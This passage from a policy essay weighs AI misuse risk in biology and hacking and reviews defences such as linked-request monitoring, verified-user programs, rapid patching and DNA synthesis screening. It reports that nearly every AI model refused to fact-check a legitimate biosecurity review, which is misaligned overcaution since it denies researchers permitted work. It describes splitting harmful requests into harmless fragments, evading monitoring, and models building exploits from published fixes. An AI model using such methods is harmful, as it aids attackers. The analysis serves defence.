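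The answer key itself can be doubtful. Brown and colleagues ended up with 50 biology questions whose answers were not backed by laboratory results. They kept a question only if three strong models gave the same answer, and they treated that agreement as a proxy for correctness.

Agreement is good evidence if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three models gets 20% of four-option questions wrong and picks at random among the wrong options. All three will rarely agree on a wrong answer, so only about 0.2% of the key will be wrong. If they all learned the same mistakes from similar sources, 20% of the key will be wrong, and a model that shares those mistakes will get credit for them.

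A later filter could make this worse. Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models fail, so they dropped those that weak models answered correctly according to the key. A question with a wrong key is more likely to pass this filter, because a weak model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Models' scores on the questions closely followed their scores on other biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which is somewhat reassuring. The small number of questions is a separate problem, because a score near 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way as an estimate of how a model would do on similar questions.

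Brown and colleagues also wrote 15 questions about hacking, and splitting helped less with these than with the biology questions. They attribute this partly to the models answering many of the hacking questions when asked directly, which left less for splitting to add. The result is weak grounds for prioritising biology, because the scores only measure whether an attacker gets an answer, and an answer takes an attacker much less of the way to a finished product in biology than in software. Fifteen questions are also too few for a firm comparison.

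The formula uses the probability that the assembled whole works. A text score overestimates this probability if people can't carry out what they read, and underestimates it if the model would mainly have helped with problems during the work, which written tests seldom include. Cyber tests also have errors, since nobody defends the networks, but evaluators can repeat them with every new model. The strongest model's runs on the hardened cyber range cost a median of $168 each, so the $1.9 million spent on the laboratory trial would pay for about 11,000 of them.

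### When a free model can do the whole task

Like uplift, the increase in the formula counts only what the attacker couldn't achieve otherwise, so a guarded model adds nothing to a task that a freely available model can do on its own. In Field A, if a freely available model alone gave a 0.6 chance of success, it would cause all 300 extra successes, and a guarded model's refusals would prevent none of them.

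This makes the lag of open-weight models important, especially in hacking, where success doesn't depend on a laboratory. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model. Estimates depend on the model and the tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in cyber ability to a closed model from February, but closer in overall ability to one from the previous December.

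Detecting split requests helps only while free models lag behind guarded ones. Suppose a new guarded model makes Field A's extra 300 successes a year possible, and a free model catches up after six and a half months. Perfect detection would prevent about 160 of those successes in the first year and none after that, unless a newer guarded model opened another gap.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that this progress has made the debate about restricting the strongest closed models irrelevant. That goes too far if defenders use the time before open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards. It also warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match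 the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Developers of open-weight models can also create such a period. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A guarded model can still be useful to an attacker who has a free model of equal ability. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose own computer runs a model at one token per second, while the developer's service runs the same model a hundred times as fast. The service would help considerably with work that needs many attempts. It may also come with better tools than the attacker has.

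### Defences for software

A software attacker can join and test the fragments in private, so a developer may see only the requests. A series of harmless-looking requests can provide more evidence about a user than a single one. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are 1.5 times as likely as other people to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the user is an attacker from 0.01% to about 0.015%. Twenty of them, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raise the chance to about 25%.

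Brown and colleagues found that monitoring a user's requests together detected more misuse than judging each one alone, but attackers could still often evade it. The method also depends on the developer being able to link the requests to a stable account, which is hard to guarantee. After Anthropic banned the accounts of one company that resold access to its models, the operator was back within days.

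Even when monitoring works, three out of four users at the 25% level are innocent. A developer who banned them all would lose many legitimate customers, including people whose job is to test the security of their own networks. It is more sensible to ask these users to show who they are and what they are working on.

A developer that verifies security professionals in advance can be stricter with unknown users without taking a useful tool away from defenders. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic blocks requests for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, and sends riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals in the program keep using the models.

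The third defence is quick repair, which benefits from the same properties of software that help attackers. Defenders can have an AI system search their own code for flaws, confirm each one by running the program, write a fix, and rerun the tests to check whether anything else broke. They can then copy the fix to every user at almost no cost.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how quickly defenders can find and fix flaws with AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in February 2026, more than were reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In April, with access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security flaws, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.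 Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

That conclusion is too optimistic for software that people are slow to update. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and AI has made it much easier to act on that information. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built eight working attacks without human help. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done the same for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

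The time it takes to install fixes therefore matters more than it used to. Suppose users install a fix at an even rate over 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to turn the fix into an attack, a third of users are still exposed when the attack comes. If attackers need only one day, 97% are. To get back to a third, everyone would have to install the fix within a day and a half. Browsers that update themselves might manage this, but a factory that can stop its machines only a few times a year could not.

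### Defences for biology and chemistry

An AI system that diagnoses failed experiments can supply some of the checks that biology and chemistry lack. Developers therefore have reason to be more careful with requests for a diagnosis than with requests for facts, which are often in textbooks.

These requests may also reveal more than requests for fragments, because the user has to describe what they made and how it failed. The weapons builders in Yemen, for example, went back to Claude within hours of their failed rocket test. But innocent scientists' experiments often fail too, so a developer can't treat every such request as suspicious. It could answer general questions for everyone and require verification for detailed help with sensitive work.

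Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its five biological cases. An automatic filter can't reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical work, so it can't allow all the beneficial uses while blocking all the harmful ones. The company now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users. Credentials don't establish intent either, since the people in the five cases were working scientists.

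Controls on materials avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on what someone tries to obtain rather than what they asked an AI system. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In DNA synthesis screening, these companies compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is.

Suppose screening stopped 80% of the attempts in Field B that would otherwise have succeeded. The chance of success would fall from 0.001 to 0.0002 without the fragments and from 0.002 to 0.0004 with them, so the expected harm added by the fragments would fall from 500 to 100. The total expected harm from all five attempts would fall from 1,000 to 200. Perfect detection of split requests would reduce the total only to 500, because it wouldn't affect attackers' chance of success without the fragments. Screening works just as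 well against someone who got all their advice from a free model.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces changes in US screening rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an order that made screening a condition of federal research funding. Another order reversed that one in mid-2025 and left the future of screening unclear.

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. The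 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy has large gaps. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and that a later administration could revise it. It also doesn't come fully into force until October 2027, 11 months from now. Open-weight models lag by less than that in cyber, so advice that only guarded models can give today may be freely available before the control on materials is fully in force.

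Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded work, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers all suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines efforts to write rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

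Chemistry has an older form of the same defence, because governments restrict trade in many of the substances that chemical weapons require.

### The burden on legitimate research

Many more people study diseases than try to spread them, so most of the people these controls delay will have done nothing wrong. Turner was trying to make the field safer when he had AI agents fact-check his review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried ended up refusing because of the subject, and he eventually did the checking himself.

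Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the new American screening policy to add greatly to biosafety officers' workload, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

The burden of screening depends largely on how often it flags harmless orders. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders a year and each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve. If the system flags 1% of these orders, the supplier needs 500 hours of staff time, or less than a third of one person's year. If it flags 10%, the supplier needs 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees, and ten times as many customers have to wait. Researchers therefore also benefit from good tests of the screening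 systems.

Some of the companies that would have to do this work have asked for a law requiring it. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening in June 2026, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says the group behind the letter also included life sciences researchers. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, because they compete with others that save money by not screening. Their support is good evidence that suppliers can bear the cost, but weaker evidence about the cost to a small laboratory.

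Advocates of screening can also set limits on the burden it places on customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives four targets for 2030 from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. Policies and public disclosures shouldn't make it easy to identify suppliers that might let a dangerous order through.

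AI developers will find it harder to verify users without burdening them. According to the passage from Anthropic's report that Bettelheim and Owens quote, developers will need "account and institutional signals" to confirm that users are legitimate, and will have to keep some data to detect misuse. A scientist at a large university can easily supply such signals, but an independent researcher or a new company may not be able to. Some researchers also won't want a developer to keep records of their unpublished work. Developers can reduce the burden by restricting only the most sensitive requests, but the five biological cases show how hard it is to decide which requests those are.

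Some defences don't require anyone to judge a researcher's purpose. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for pandemics. Both would reduce the harm per success, and they would help just as much in a natural outbreak. If they halved the harm per success in Field B, the added harm would fall from 500 to 250, below Field A's 300.
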